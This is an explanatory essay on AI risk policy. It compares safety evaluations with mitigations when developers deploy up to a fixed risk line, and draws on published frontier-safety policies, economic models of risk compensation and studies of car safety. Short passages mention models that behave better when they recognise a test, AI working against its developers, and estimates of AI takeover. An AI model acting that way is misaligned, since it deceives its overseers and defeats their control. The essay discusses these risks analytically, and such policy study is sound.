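# Measuring AI risk better versus reducing it, when developers deploy up to a fixed line

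## What does it mean to deploy up to a fixed line of acceptable risk?

Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI systems have published policies on how much danger they will accept in a system they release. The policies address severe dangers: a system might help someone make a biological weapon, break into well-defended computer networks, or work against its developers in ways they cannot undo. Some safety work measures how dangerous a system is, and some makes the system less dangerous. If a developer releases any system that falls below a set level of risk, these two kinds of work enter its decision at different points and can have quite different effects on the expected harm.

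Suppose a developer has decided in advance to release no system with more than a 10 in 10,000 chance of causing severe harm while in use. That ceiling is its *deployment line*. Its staff assess a new system and put the chance at 4 in 10,000, which is the *estimated risk*. The chance is actually 20 in 10,000. This is the *true risk*, the chance of severe harm that the system poses as deployed, regardless of what anyone believes. The developer releases the system because the estimated risk is below the line.

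Nobody in the story ever sees the 20, and nobody would in real life either, because a system either leads to a catastrophe or doesn't, and you can learn little about the odds from one outcome. The true risk is roughly the share of releases that would end in disaster if there were a great many just like this one. This quantity is somewhat fictional, but without it an estimate of the risk couldn't be wrong.

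An estimate below the true risk is an *optimistic error*. One way to get it is a *false pass*, where a dangerous system comes through a test looking acceptable. A developer that worries about this can keep a *safety margin*, a gap between its central estimate and the line. It might, say, release only systems it puts at 5 in 10,000 or less. (In this case that would not have helped.)

The *risk taken*, meaning the expected harm from all the developer's release decisions together, is what matters in the end. If every severe harm counts as equally bad, this release adds an expected 20 severe harms per 10,000 such releases. A withheld system adds zero, however dangerous it would have been. Counting it as zero is slightly generous to the developer, which may well use the system internally, so internal use is best treated as a separate deployment.

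### What each kind of work moves

The developer could do more work before deciding whether to release. Its *default decision*, what it would do without further testing, is to release.

The developer could run an evaluation, which is a test of what a system can do or tends to do. For example, staff might give the system a copy of a well-defended network and see whether it breaks in without help. They could also use interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, to look for signs that the model recognises a test and behaves better during it. Both are forms of *measurement* because they change the estimate of risk without changing the system.

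A *mitigation* lowers the true risk of a given system. One example is a classifier, a separate model that screens requests and answers and blocks the dangerous ones. Anthropic (2026), in plans from 2024 that are still on its policy page, describes classifiers that update their score while the answer is being written, so that filtering doesn't keep the user waiting.

Suppose the evaluation goes badly and the staff raise their estimate to 18. Or suppose they skip the evaluation, add a filter that removes three quarters of the danger, and judge its effect correctly.

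| Work done before release (line at 10) | Estimated risk | True risk | Decision | Risk taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 20 | Release | 20 |
| Evaluation | 18 | 20 | Withhold | 0 |
| Filter | 1 | 5 | Release | 5 |

*All figures are chances in 10,000.*

The evaluation did not change how dangerous the system was. It reduced the risk the developer took only because it raised the estimate above the line. If it had raised the estimate from 4 to 9, the developer would have known more about the risk but still released the system, taking the full risk of 20. An interpretability finding works in the same way. The filter lowers the true risk directly, but it lowers the estimate only by as much as the staff think it reduces the risk. (This leaves aside *risk compensation*, where people use a safer system more dangerously and lose some or all of the gain.) None of this work moves the line, which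 only the developer can change.

### How developers write the line

Most of the published policies contain no figure like 10 in 10,000. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) comes closest to a plain fixed line. In it, the company committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would "keep risks below acceptable levels". GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of the policy defined "acceptable" through a series of capability levels, each with required protections, and that Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put the protections in place before reaching the next level.

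Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is the successor to that text, following a rewrite in February 2026. It still starts from capabilities. One threshold covers systems that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. Another covers systems that could replace one of the few hundred specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new weapon of that kind. For each threshold, Anthropic lists what it plans to do and what it thinks every developer should do. For the first, it says a developer should make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm through its products or through stolen models.

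"Significantly more likely" is about as close as that wording gets to a probability, and it does not specify how much more likely. Anthropic also gives its estimates in words. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describes the expected harm from known misalignment (a model's pursuit of aims its developers did not intend) as "low", and severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed as "very unlikely".

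The policy puts a number on one threshold, for automated research. Anthropic counts it as met if its models could replace all its research staff at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in pace for reasons that plausibly include the automation of research. The doubling measures the pace of progress rather than the risk. In their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), evaluators from the nonprofit METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's newsletter piece *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just under the doubling, and that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards "not crossed".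 According to the same piece, Anthropic told investors in November that it had now met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models rather than what it has seen in current ones.

OpenAI also sorts systems by capability. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas of dangerous capability, called Tracked Categories. In May, OpenAI (2026) described the framework as still the foundation of its approach, but by August the company was rewriting it, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The top level for cybersecurity is "Critical". According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI’s Upcoming Astra AI Shows Major Cybersecurity Breakthroughs*, a model reaches this level if it can find unknown flaws and build working attacks on them across many hardened, real-world critical systems without human intervention. It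 also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal.

Reaching a level triggers a requirement for safeguards. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised stronger requirements for "sufficiently minimizing" severe risks. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), if the company judges the remaining risk unacceptable, it delays the release or adds protections until the risk comes down. A forum critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, complains that the passages on safeguards generally don't specify how sure OpenAI must be that the protections work, and that the document is therefore not much of a commitment.

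Google DeepMind similarly based the 2024 and 2025 versions of its Frontier Safety Framework on "Critical Capability Levels" at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without added protections.

### What a numerical line keeps and what it loses

So a line at 10 in 10,000 is a simplification, not any company's actual policy. But as in real decisions, someone compares a judgement about a system with a standard set beforehand, and the result determines whether the system is deployed as it is. A small change in that judgement can reverse the decision if the judgement was close to the standard, while even a large change may have no effect if it was far away.

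A single figure for risk as deployed obscures the distinction between capability and risk, because it combines whether a model is over a capability threshold with whether its safeguards are enough. OpenAI designated its model Astra as Critical in September 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains this to mean that, with the right tools and access, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems with nobody guiding each step. Filtering users' requests does not make Astra any less able to do this, so the model stays over the capability threshold however good the filter is. OpenAI must still judge separately whether the safeguards are enough.

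A fixed line also leaves out the burden of proof. A month before the designation, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced only that it could not rule out the Critical level, and it tightened its controls on that basis. This test is closer to asking whether the top of the plausible range lies above the line than whether the best guess does, so ignorance alone can put a system on the wrong side. It works like a safety margin that widens when the evidence is poor.

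Such a margin has proved hard to quantify. The first version of Anthropic's policy called for a sixfold "scaling buffer" between the models it tested and the next threshold. In October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that it had not designed its evaluations in one domain to establish that buffer, and that it could not confidently predict such a buffer with its techniques. It replaced the figure with more general requirements.

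A fixed number also leaves out the other factors a developer weighs. Anthropic commits to explaining in its risk reports whether the benefits of its models justify their risks, and it allows itself to argue that its systems add little to the risk other companies' systems already create. For a developer that reasons this way, the line depends on the expected benefits and on what its rivals are doing.

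### The cave

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's framework fits these terms rather well. In *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025), he names three "security factors" that decide whether a civilisation develops very powerful AI without losing control of it. Safety progress is the ability to develop more capable AI safely. Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a given development would be. Capability restraint is the ability to steer or hold back when safety requires it.

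In his simple model, each developer has a capability frontier, meaning the most powerful systems it has built or deployed so far, and a safety range, meaning the most powerful systems it could build or deploy safely. The aim is to keep the frontier inside the range. Safety progress widens the range, developers use risk evaluation to locate the frontier and the range, and restraint stops the frontier from moving beyond the range.

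In another analogy, an expedition is crossing a dark cave, parts of which are covered in a toxic slime that releases poison gas when touched. The explorers have a heat-lamp that melts the slime without releasing the gas. They also have a fairly weak flashlight, and the slime is hard to see. The heat-lamp represents safety progress, which removes the hazard, and the flashlight represents risk evaluation, which shows where the hazard is. Restraint means waiting until the slime is gone or walking around it.

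Here, the heat-lamp stands for lowering the true risk, and the flashlight for changing the estimate of it. The deployment line is the rule for when the explorers walk on, and restraint is whatever makes them follow it. Carlsmith mainly has loss of control in mind, but he says in his notes that the model extends to other risks that grow with capability, and that it works for any fixed safety standard, including "a given probability of failure". He also acknowledges that evaluation and safety progress overlap, since making a system safe and understanding when it is safe are closely tied. Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, names the same three ingredients in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He writes that the danger of losing control of a model depends on how carefully it is trained, how much people can see of its inner workings, and whether its developers will stop, by choice or under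 compulsion, at signs of trouble.

For Carlsmith all three factors can improve, restraint among them. A fixed line amounts to holding restraint still while the other two change.

### The line as an assumption

The fixed line is a simplifying assumption, and real lines move. Anthropic has reworded its threshold for automated research several times. In July 2026 it specified that the threshold would not count as crossed if overall progress were steady or slowing, even if AI tools were making that progress dramatically faster than it would be without them. The company says the threshold is meant to capture the onset of runaway self-improvement and has been difficult to pin down. That may well be right, but a line isn't fixed if the developer can redraw it while systems are approaching it.

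A fixed line changes what a developer releases only if it is a *binding line*, one that keeps the developer from releasing something it would otherwise release. The imagined line of 10 was binding when the estimate was 18 but not when it was 4. It also would not bind a developer that would stop at 3 anyway, or one that sets the line aside whenever a release matters enough. Under Anthropic's current policy, whether the line binds depends largely on competitors. If Anthropic has a model past the automated-research threshold and clear evidence that no rival will have one soon, it commits to delaying development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. If every rival with such a model, or close to having one, has strong safety measures, it commits to matching those measures. In other cases, it says it would "strongly consider" pausing.

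The results depend heavily on whether the line actually constrains the developer. Suppose a developer will release the system described at the start, with its true risk of 20, whatever its staff find. The evaluation can raise the estimate to 18, or even to the correct 20, but the risk taken stays at 20. The filter still lowers it to 5.

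## What happens to risk when a mitigation works and the line stays put?

In the earlier example, a filter cut a system's chance of causing severe harm from 20 in 10,000 to 5. A developer with a line at 10 now has room to spare. It could keep the same system and accept the lower risk, or it could use the room to release something more capable. Assume for now that the developer judges its risks correctly, including the effect of its own mitigations. (A developer that overrates them can overshoot, which is a separate problem.)

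### Staying on the line

Here is a simple formula for P, the chance that a deployment does not end in catastrophe:

P = exp(−C/S)

C is the capability of the deployed system, S is the amount of safety work behind it, and P is the chance of avoiding catastrophe. P is 1 when C is zero and falls towards zero as C grows relative to S. When C is very small compared with S, the chance of catastrophe is very nearly C/S, so a line at 10 in 10,000 allows about 1 unit of capability for every 1,000 units of safety work.

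Suppose safety work doubles from 1,000 units to 2,000. If the developer kept capability at 1 unit, the risk would halve to 5 in 10,000. A developer that deploys up to its line raises capability to 2 units instead, which returns the risk to 10 in 10,000. The mitigation worked, since any given system is safer than it would have been, but the developer used the whole gain to increase capability.

In practice, systems come one at a time, and a mitigation that works can then increase the risk taken. Suppose a system has a risk of 36 in 10,000, which is above the line, so the developer withholds it and takes no risk. A filter that removes three quarters of that risk lowers it to 9 in 10,000. The developer then releases the system, and the risk taken rises from zero to 9 in 10,000. The line limits the risk of each released system, but a good mitigation can still add to the total.

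A working mitigation also leaves risk unchanged when the line is set at zero risk. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms and a safety threshold that rises at a steady rate. There is no danger as long as the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Firms that "pace" keep their capabilities exactly at the threshold, so if safety research speeds up, their capabilities grow faster by the same amount and the risk stays at zero.

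### Trammell's developer, which has no line

The economist Philip Trammell drops the line and has the developer weigh the danger against the benefits. He scores a catastrophe as 0. If there is no catastrophe, the developer gets C + k, where k is how much better life without AI is than a catastrophe. He measures capability by its value to the developer, so one more unit of C is always worth one more unit of benefit. People outside the company do the safety work first, and the developer then chooses C to maximise its expected benefit:

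exp(−C/S) × (C + k)

To find the best choice, differentiate with respect to C, which gives exp(−C/S) × [1 − (C + k)/S]. This is zero when C + k = S, so the developer chooses

C = S − k

or deploys nothing if S is smaller than k. Putting this choice back into the survival formula gives P = exp(−(1 − k/S)).

If k = 0, meaning the developer thinks life without AI is as bad as a catastrophe, then P is 1/e, or about 0.368, for any amount of safety work, because the developer's response cancels the mitigation completely. If k is positive, which Trammell presumes is more typical, survival falls as safety work increases. Safety work raises survival only if the developer thinks life without AI is worse than a catastrophe, because only then is the developer's response too weak to cancel the mitigation completely.

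With k = 2, the numbers are as follows.

| Safety work (S) | Capability chosen (C) | C/S | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.607 |
| 10 | 8 | 0.80 | 0.449 |
| 20 | 18 | 0.90 | 0.407 |
| 100 | 98 | 0.98 | 0.375 |

When safety work increases from 10 units to 20, the developer raises its capability from 8 to 18, and survival drops from 0.449 to 0.407. If the developer had kept its capability at 8, survival would have risen to 0.670.

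The developer is acting sensibly by its own standards, even though the result looks perverse. An extra unit of capability raises the benefit of surviving by a proportion 1/(C + k) and lowers the chance of surviving by a proportion 1/S. The developer adds capability until these proportions are equal. When S doubles, the proportional loss halves, so the developer adds capability until C + k also doubles, from 10 to 20. Because k is still 2, C more than doubles, from 8 to 18. The developer's expected benefit rises from about 4.5 to 8.1.

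Trammell compares this to shopping. If a government pays for research that makes carrots cheaper to grow, people will probably buy more carrots, but they may buy more potatoes or fewer. In his model, capability corresponds to the carrots and survival to the potatoes. Safety work reduces how much survival the developer gives up for each unit of capability, so at S = 20 it gives up half as much as at S = 10. A developer with a positive k responds by increasing capability so much that survival falls.

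These figures are not forecasts. The developer here oddly accepts a better-than-even chance of catastrophe because the benefits keep growing with capability. Full compensation doesn't require the exponential formula, though. If survival is 1 − C²/S and k = 0, the best choice is C = √(S/3), and survival stays at two thirds however much safety work anyone does.

The developer in the table raises the risk it accepts from 55 per cent to 59 per cent as its systems become safer to build. A developer with a binding line looks better by comparison, because it would use the safety gain to increase capability only until risk returned to its starting level.

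### What keeps some of the gain

Added capability fully offsets a mitigation's reduction in risk only if the developer wants more capability, can get it quickly, and was holding back out of concern for safety. If any of these conditions is missing, the mitigation still lowers risk somewhat.

Extra capability may stop being useful at some point. Suppose that in Trammell's model the developer gains nothing from capability beyond 18 units. It reaches that ceiling at S = 20, where the probability of survival is 0.407. Further safety work doesn't lead the developer to deploy more, so survival rises to 0.638 at S = 40 and 0.835 at S = 100. Over the whole range of S, survival starts at 1, when nobody deploys anything, then falls before rising again.

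Trammell thinks aviation followed this pattern. If aircraft still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes did, nobody would fly and there would be fewer crashes. Early safety improvements made people willing to fly. Later ones greatly lowered the chance of a crash per flight, because passengers have little to gain from more reckless flying. He concedes that the sharp turn at the ceiling is unrealistic, since a slightly safer plane probably still leads to slightly more careless flying.

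Compensation also takes time. A developer that adds a filter to a system already in use lowers the risk at once, and the risk stays lower until the developer releases something more capable. This lag makes compensation hard to detect. A safety researcher who publishes a technique and sees no speedup in releases the next month has learned very little about what developers will do with it over several years.

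It also matters which systems a mitigation makes safer. Trammell recommends looking for work that makes a moderately capable system much safer without doing the same for a very capable one. Suppose a developer sits at its line with 1 unit of capability, and a new filter halves the risk of any system up to that size but does nothing for larger ones. The larger systems are still over the line, so the developer stays where it is and the risk falls to 5 in 10,000. A general technique that halved the risk at every size would have let it double its capability. (Among the alternatives to safety work, he mentions caps on capability and evaluations that tell a developer its risk is higher than it thinks.)

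### When the line doesn't bind

A developer that never held back for safety's sake has no restraint to relax when its systems get safer. In a 2022 working paper, Robert Trager and four colleagues set out the Safety-Performance Tradeoff model, which shows how this works among competing companies. Modeling Cooperation, which built an interactive version with Trager, starts by asking how the following could happen. Researchers find a cheap way to align many AI systems, every company learns of it, and some years later the deployed systems are just as risky as before.

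In the model, each company chooses how much risk to accept, and accepting more gives it a more capable system if no disaster occurs. The breakthrough reduces the risk at every level of performance, but companies may respond by increasing performance to beat their rivals, which can cancel the entire safety gain.

But the curve ends at what the model calls the performance boundary, where improving performance further becomes prohibitively expensive. Companies that care little about safety already operate there. They can't respond to a safer technique by increasing performance, so any safety improvement reduces the risk. Companies that care somewhat about safety operate short of the boundary, and a small improvement may only encourage them to move towards it. Total safety starts to rise once the improvement is large enough to bring them to the boundary.

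So mitigations help most where developers are least cautious. This result assumes that the boundary stays put. Modeling Cooperation acknowledges that safety research might also help companies build more capable systems, which would move the boundary outwards and bring back some compensation. In some versions of the model, an improvement raises the total risk, as it does in Trammell's. Modeling Cooperation considers that highly unlikely in practice, because it requires both an improvement that works at every level of performance and a particular rule for who wins the race.

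Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies racing through a period in which AI systems increasingly do AI research. In the baseline, each puts 5 per cent of its computing power into safety and the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent. If every company had to put 25 per cent into safety, the chance would fall to 53.6 per cent, a large drop in a model that has no fixed line. If the companies instead agreed on a common share of computing power for capability research, chosen in their joint interest, the chance would fall to 4.1 per cent. The 75 per cent and the length of the race come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the figures illustrate a mechanism and don't measure any real company's risk.

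Mitigation can also make restraint more likely. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that races gains on one that paces itself to stay at the safety threshold, but the faster the threshold rises, the less a firm gives up by pacing. Faster safety progress therefore lets two self-interested firms sustain pacing under a wider range of conditions, and shrinks the range in which both firms racing flat out is an equilibrium. But when danger grows in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

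The effect of a mitigation depends on what the developer holds fixed, which may not be a level of risk. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes a developer that will give up only a fixed amount of usefulness for safety, perhaps because its staff have threatened to quit unless it makes concessions. If someone invents a safeguard that reduces usefulness less, the developer can get more safety for the same sacrifice, and the risk falls. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems that may be working against their developers, doubts that a numerical cap on risk will ever constrain companies. It expects them to run something like a 10 or 20 per cent chance per year of AI taking over, a level that regulators would find insane if they believed it. It thinks a company that formally met such a cap would almost certainly have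 done so through an inaccurate risk assessment.

If that is right, the fixed-line model overstates how much of a mitigation's benefit developers will offset by deploying more capable models. Trammell guessed that this offsetting was weak when he wrote, because safety concerns weren't holding developers back much. He expects it to strengthen if developers can one day build systems that promise enormous benefits and carry large risks. He offers a possible early case in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly. This makes models more reliable, which may have made some companies comfortable releasing more capable ones. Nobody in this literature has measured whether it did.

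### Drivers and racing drivers

The best measurements of risk compensation come from cars, and economists have disagreed about them for fifty years. In the 1960s, the US government required new cars to have seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns, padded instrument panels and other safety features (Econlib, *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*). Peltzman argued in *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975) that drivers had responded by taking more risks. He recalls in a Chicago Booth interview, *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, that his research assistant estimated what the death rate would have been without the rules, compared it with the actual rate, and couldn't find any benefit.

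Peltzman concluded that additional deaths among people outside the cars had cancelled out the lives saved inside them. *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977) countered with studies in which seat belts and the new designs had substantially reduced deaths among occupants in crashes. Both findings can be true, since a belt can save the driver while faster driving kills a pedestrian. But other researchers could not reproduce a full offset. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) reran Peltzman's basic model on richer data and found little or no sign of offsetting. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some, but the direct effect of the safety devices appeared to "swamp" it. *Buckle up or slow down?* (Chirinko and Harper, 1993) found a larger offset,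 imprecisely estimated, that would leave safety rules with only a modest net benefit.

National totals don't show who bought the safer cars. *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data* (Winston, Maheshri and Mannering, 2006) therefore followed 1,307 individual drivers in Washington State from 1992 to 1996. Of these, 271 switched to a car with an airbag and 270 to one with antilock brakes. Cautious drivers were more likely to get each device. After allowing for this, the researchers found no significant effect of either device on collisions or injuries, and inferred that drivers had traded the added safety for quicker trips.

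That inference is weaker than it looks, because the study had no data on how fast anyone drove and its sample contained only 16 accidents with an evident injury or worse. Early engineering estimates were that airbags would cut the chance of injury by a fifth, which would be very hard to detect in 16 accidents. The finding on collisions deserves more weight because there were over 600 of them.

Compensation shows up more clearly in motor racing, and it is easier to study there because the cars are similar, safety equipment is compulsory and the drivers are all highly skilled (Building Speed, *NASCAR Drivers’ Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect*, 2015). *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly* (Sobel and Nesbit, 2007) found strong evidence, in records from the American stock-car series NASCAR between 1972 and 1993, that drivers became more reckless as their cars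 became safer. Total injuries still fell, according to Jayski's *Study* (2007), because the extra recklessness didn't outweigh the better protection. A Formula One study, *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* (2011), comes closer to the fixed-line result. It estimates that safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average.

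Some of the harm can also move to other people. *Rubbin' Is Racin'* (Pope and Tollison, 2010) found that a major NASCAR safety rule led to more accidents on the track and greater danger to spectators and pit crews.

Estimates for ordinary roads range from almost no compensation to full compensation, and the middle of that range seems most likely. Trammell's explanation for the difference is that a commuter gains a few minutes by driving recklessly, while a racing driver who goes slightly faster may win. Competing AI developers seem closer to the racing drivers. In both cases, others share the danger. In Gan's model, this is one reason companies race, since each counts only its own part of the added hazard. But drivers can speed up as soon as they feel safer, whereas a developer has to build the next system first.

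### What the extra capability is worth

When risk goes back to the line, people still get more capability from the mitigation. In the first example, they get twice as much at the same risk of 10 in 10,000. If that capability is useful to them, they are better off than before, so the safety work wasn't wasted even though the risk didn't fall.

There may also be a longer-term benefit. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue that a richer society is willing to sacrifice more for safety, so faster growth can bring risk down to a low level sooner. Their argument depends on reasonably good policy, and they acknowledge that faster progress can raise the risk if policy fails badly enough.

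Without a line, whether people gain from a mitigation depends on how much they value life without AI. Suppose that, in Trammell's example of safety work rising from 10 to 20, the public values capability as the developer does but puts a higher value, K, on life without AI. The public's expected benefit is 0.449 × (8 + K) before the mitigation and 0.407 × (18 + K) after it, so the public gains if K is below about 87 and loses if K is above it. The developer, whose k is 2, gains either way. If a line had held survival at 0.449, the public would have gained from the extra capability whatever the value of K.

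## Does a more accurate estimate tighten or loosen deployment?

Measurement can change the risk taken only by changing which systems the developer releases. Under a fixed line, better measurement sometimes makes a developer more careful, but it can also lead the developer to release a system it would otherwise have held back.

We assume for now that the estimates are unbiased, so that, for example, about 3 per cent of the systems the staff give a 3 per cent chance of catastrophe would end in one. The staff then cannot expect a test to move an estimate in a particular direction, because if they could foresee that next week's test would raise it, they should raise it today. A test distinguishes between systems that used to look alike, raising the estimate for some and lowering it for others.

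### The default decides the direction

Suppose the developer would release a system by default. A new result changes that decision only if it raises the estimated risk above the line, in which case the developer withholds the system. So the result can't increase the risk the developer takes, and may reduce it.

If the developer would withhold a system by default, a more accurate estimate changes that decision only when the estimated risk is low enough to deploy. A withheld system counts as zero risk, so the more accurate estimate can only increase the risk the developer takes or leave it the same.

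This example uses larger numbers than before to keep the arithmetic readable. Some systems are dangerous, with a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and the rest are safe, with a 0.1 per cent chance. Without a test, nobody can tell which is which. The deployment line is at 2 per cent.

If one system in ten is dangerous, the estimated risk of an untested system is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 1.09 per cent, and the developer releases every system. A perfect test would identify the dangerous systems, and the developer would release only the other nine in ten. The risk taken would fall to 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 per cent per system assessed.

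If three systems in ten are dangerous, the estimated risk of an untested system is 3.07 per cent. That is above the line, so the developer releases nothing and takes no risk. A perfect test would let it release the seven in ten that are safe, raising the risk it takes to 0.07 per cent.

| Share of systems that are dangerous | Estimate without a test | Default | Risk taken without a test | Risk taken with a perfect test |
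|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.09% | Release | 1.09% | 0.09% |
| 19% | 1.98% | Release | 1.98% | 0.08% |
| 20% | 2.08% | Hold | 0 | 0.08% |
| 30% | 3.07% | Hold | 0 | 0.07% |

Systems at 19 and 20 per cent are almost equally dangerous, and a developer with a perfect test takes almost the same risk in both cases. The test lowers the risk taken by 1.9 percentage points in one case and raises it by 0.08 in the other only because the developer made opposite choices before having the test.

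A perfect test does little harm even when it loosens deployment, because the additional systems it allows are all safe. Anyone who sees some benefit in those systems might well accept an extra 0.07 per cent. An imperfect test could do more harm, because it can also allow unsafe systems.

Some tests have no effect on deployment. In the earlier case where one system in ten is dangerous, suppose a test flags 80 per cent of the dangerous systems but also 40 per cent of the safe ones. About 18 per cent of the flagged systems are dangerous, so a flag raises the estimate from 1.09 to 1.9 per cent. The new estimate is accurate, but it is still below the line. The developer therefore releases the flagged systems along with the rest, and the risk taken stays at 1.09 per cent.

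Information can also go unused when a developer is slow to act on it. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026), a study of one firm's evaluation programme, argues that evaluation is useful only if it leads to repairs that would not have been made without it. The firm received findings every two weeks but changed its production system only three times in five months. The study takes this as a sign that repairs were scarcer than information, though it acknowledges that bundling many changes into a few releases would produce the same pattern.

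### Tests that catch only some of the danger

Stay with the case where three systems in ten are dangerous and the default is to hold. Suppose a test catches a share *s* of the dangerous systems and passes all the safe ones. Of every 100 systems, 70 safe ones pass, along with 30 × (1 − *s*) dangerous ones. The estimated risk of a system that passes, in per cent, is

[0.1 × 70 + 10 × 30(1 − *s*)] / [70 + 30(1 − *s*)]

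The estimated risk of a system that passes falls as the test improves, and it reaches the 2 per cent line when *s* is about 0.45. If *s* is lower than that, the developer releases nothing, because even systems that pass are over the line. If *s* is higher, the developer releases every system that passes, and the risk taken is 3.07 − 3*s* per cent per system assessed.

| Share of dangerous systems caught | Estimated risk of a system that passes | Share of all systems released | Risk taken |
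|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.38% | 0 | 0 |
| 45% | 1.99% | 86.5% | 1.72% |
| 60% | 1.55% | 82% | 1.27% |
| 80% | 0.88% | 76% | 0.67% |
| 95% | 0.31% | 71.5% | 0.22% |
| 100% | 0.10% | 70% | 0.07% |

A test is most dangerous when it is barely good enough for the developer to release systems. With such a test, the developer releases about 87 of every 100 systems, and about 17 of those 87 are dangerous. These releases meet the developer's own standard, because each has an estimated risk just under 2 per cent and the estimate is accurate.

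Suppose researchers improve a test so that it catches 50 per cent of the dangerous systems instead of 40. The risk taken rises from zero to 1.57 per cent. If they then improve it from 50 to 60 per cent, the risk taken falls to 1.27 per cent. The same ten-point improvement can raise or lower the risk, depending on how good the test already was. Across many developers with different lines and different systems, the change would be gradual instead of a sudden jump, but the risk taken could still rise before it fell.

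Nobody is likely to know in advance which case a developer is in. If the 10 per cent and 30 per cent cases are equally common, the average risk taken without a test is 0.545 per cent. A test that catches half of the dangerous systems lowers the risk in one case and raises it in the other, and the average doubles to 1.08 per cent. The test has to catch about 77 per cent of them before the average falls below where it started. (All of this assumes that the developer knows how good its test is; one that overrates its test can start releasing even earlier.)

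### Who gains from knowing more

In economics, the *value of information* is how much having the information improves the expected result of a decision. Calculating it requires knowing what the decision-maker wants. A line at 2 per cent suits a developer that considers a catastrophe 50 times as bad as an ordinary release is good. If each release scores +1 and each catastrophe scores −50, a release with a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe breaks even on average.

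When one system in ten is dangerous, a perfect test raises this developer's expected score per system from 1 − 50 × 0.0109 = 0.455 to 0.855, a gain of 0.4. When three in ten are dangerous, it raises the expected score from zero to 0.665. So the developer gains more from the test in the second case, where the test increases the danger to everyone else.

Better information can't leave the developer worse off, because the developer can always ignore it. The statistician David Blackwell proved a more general result in the early 1950s, which *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states as an equivalence between three conditions on a pair of tests. The first is that the worse test is a noisy version of the better one, meaning that someone could reproduce the worse test's results by randomly scrambling the better test's results. The second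 is that any strategy possible with the worse test is also possible with the better one. The third is that every decision-maker who updates beliefs by the rules of probability likes the better test at least as much, whatever they believed beforehand and whatever they want.

The tests in the last table fit this pattern. Randomly erasing three in every eight flags from the test that catches 80 per cent of the dangerous systems produces a test that catches 50 per cent. Blackwell's theorem therefore ranks the 80 per cent test above the 50 per cent one for every rational user.

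Blackwell's ranking doesn't cover every pair of tests, however. Suppose another test catches 95 per cent of the dangerous systems but also flags 10 per cent of the safe ones. Neither this test nor the 80 per cent test can be turned into the other by adding noise, so which is better depends on the decision. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) calls the ranking a partial order.

The theorem's guarantee covers only the person who makes the decision. It doesn't cover a neighbour who would share in a catastrophe but gains nothing from a release. When three systems in ten are dangerous, a developer with no test releases nothing, so the neighbour faces no risk. A good enough test leads the developer to release some systems, which exposes the neighbour to some risk. The neighbour would therefore prefer the developer to have no test, however good the test becomes.

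In *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers*, Iqbal and Rainforth (2026) work out when this can happen. They study cases where one party collects data and another acts on it by a fixed rule, as when a drug company runs a trial and a regulator applies a preset test to the results. They point out that Blackwell's guarantee requires the decision-maker to choose the best action for every belief the data could produce. A fixed rule may not always choose the action that is best from the point of view of the person who bears the loss.

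They prove that, for rules that depend only on the updated belief, more informative data is guaranteed not to hurt that person if and only if their expected loss is a concave function of that belief, meaning that a straight line between any two points on its graph never goes above the graph.

The neighbour's loss fails this condition. When the developer is certain that a system is safe, it releases the system and the neighbour faces a risk of 0.1 per cent. The neighbour's risk climbs to 2 per cent as the developer's belief that the system is dangerous rises to about 19 per cent. Above that, the developer withholds the system and the risk is zero. On a graph of the neighbour's risk against the developer's belief, a straight line between the two ends runs from 0.1 per cent to zero. At a belief of 30 per cent, the line is at 0.07 per cent and the graph is at zero, and the difference equals the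 risk that a perfect test adds.

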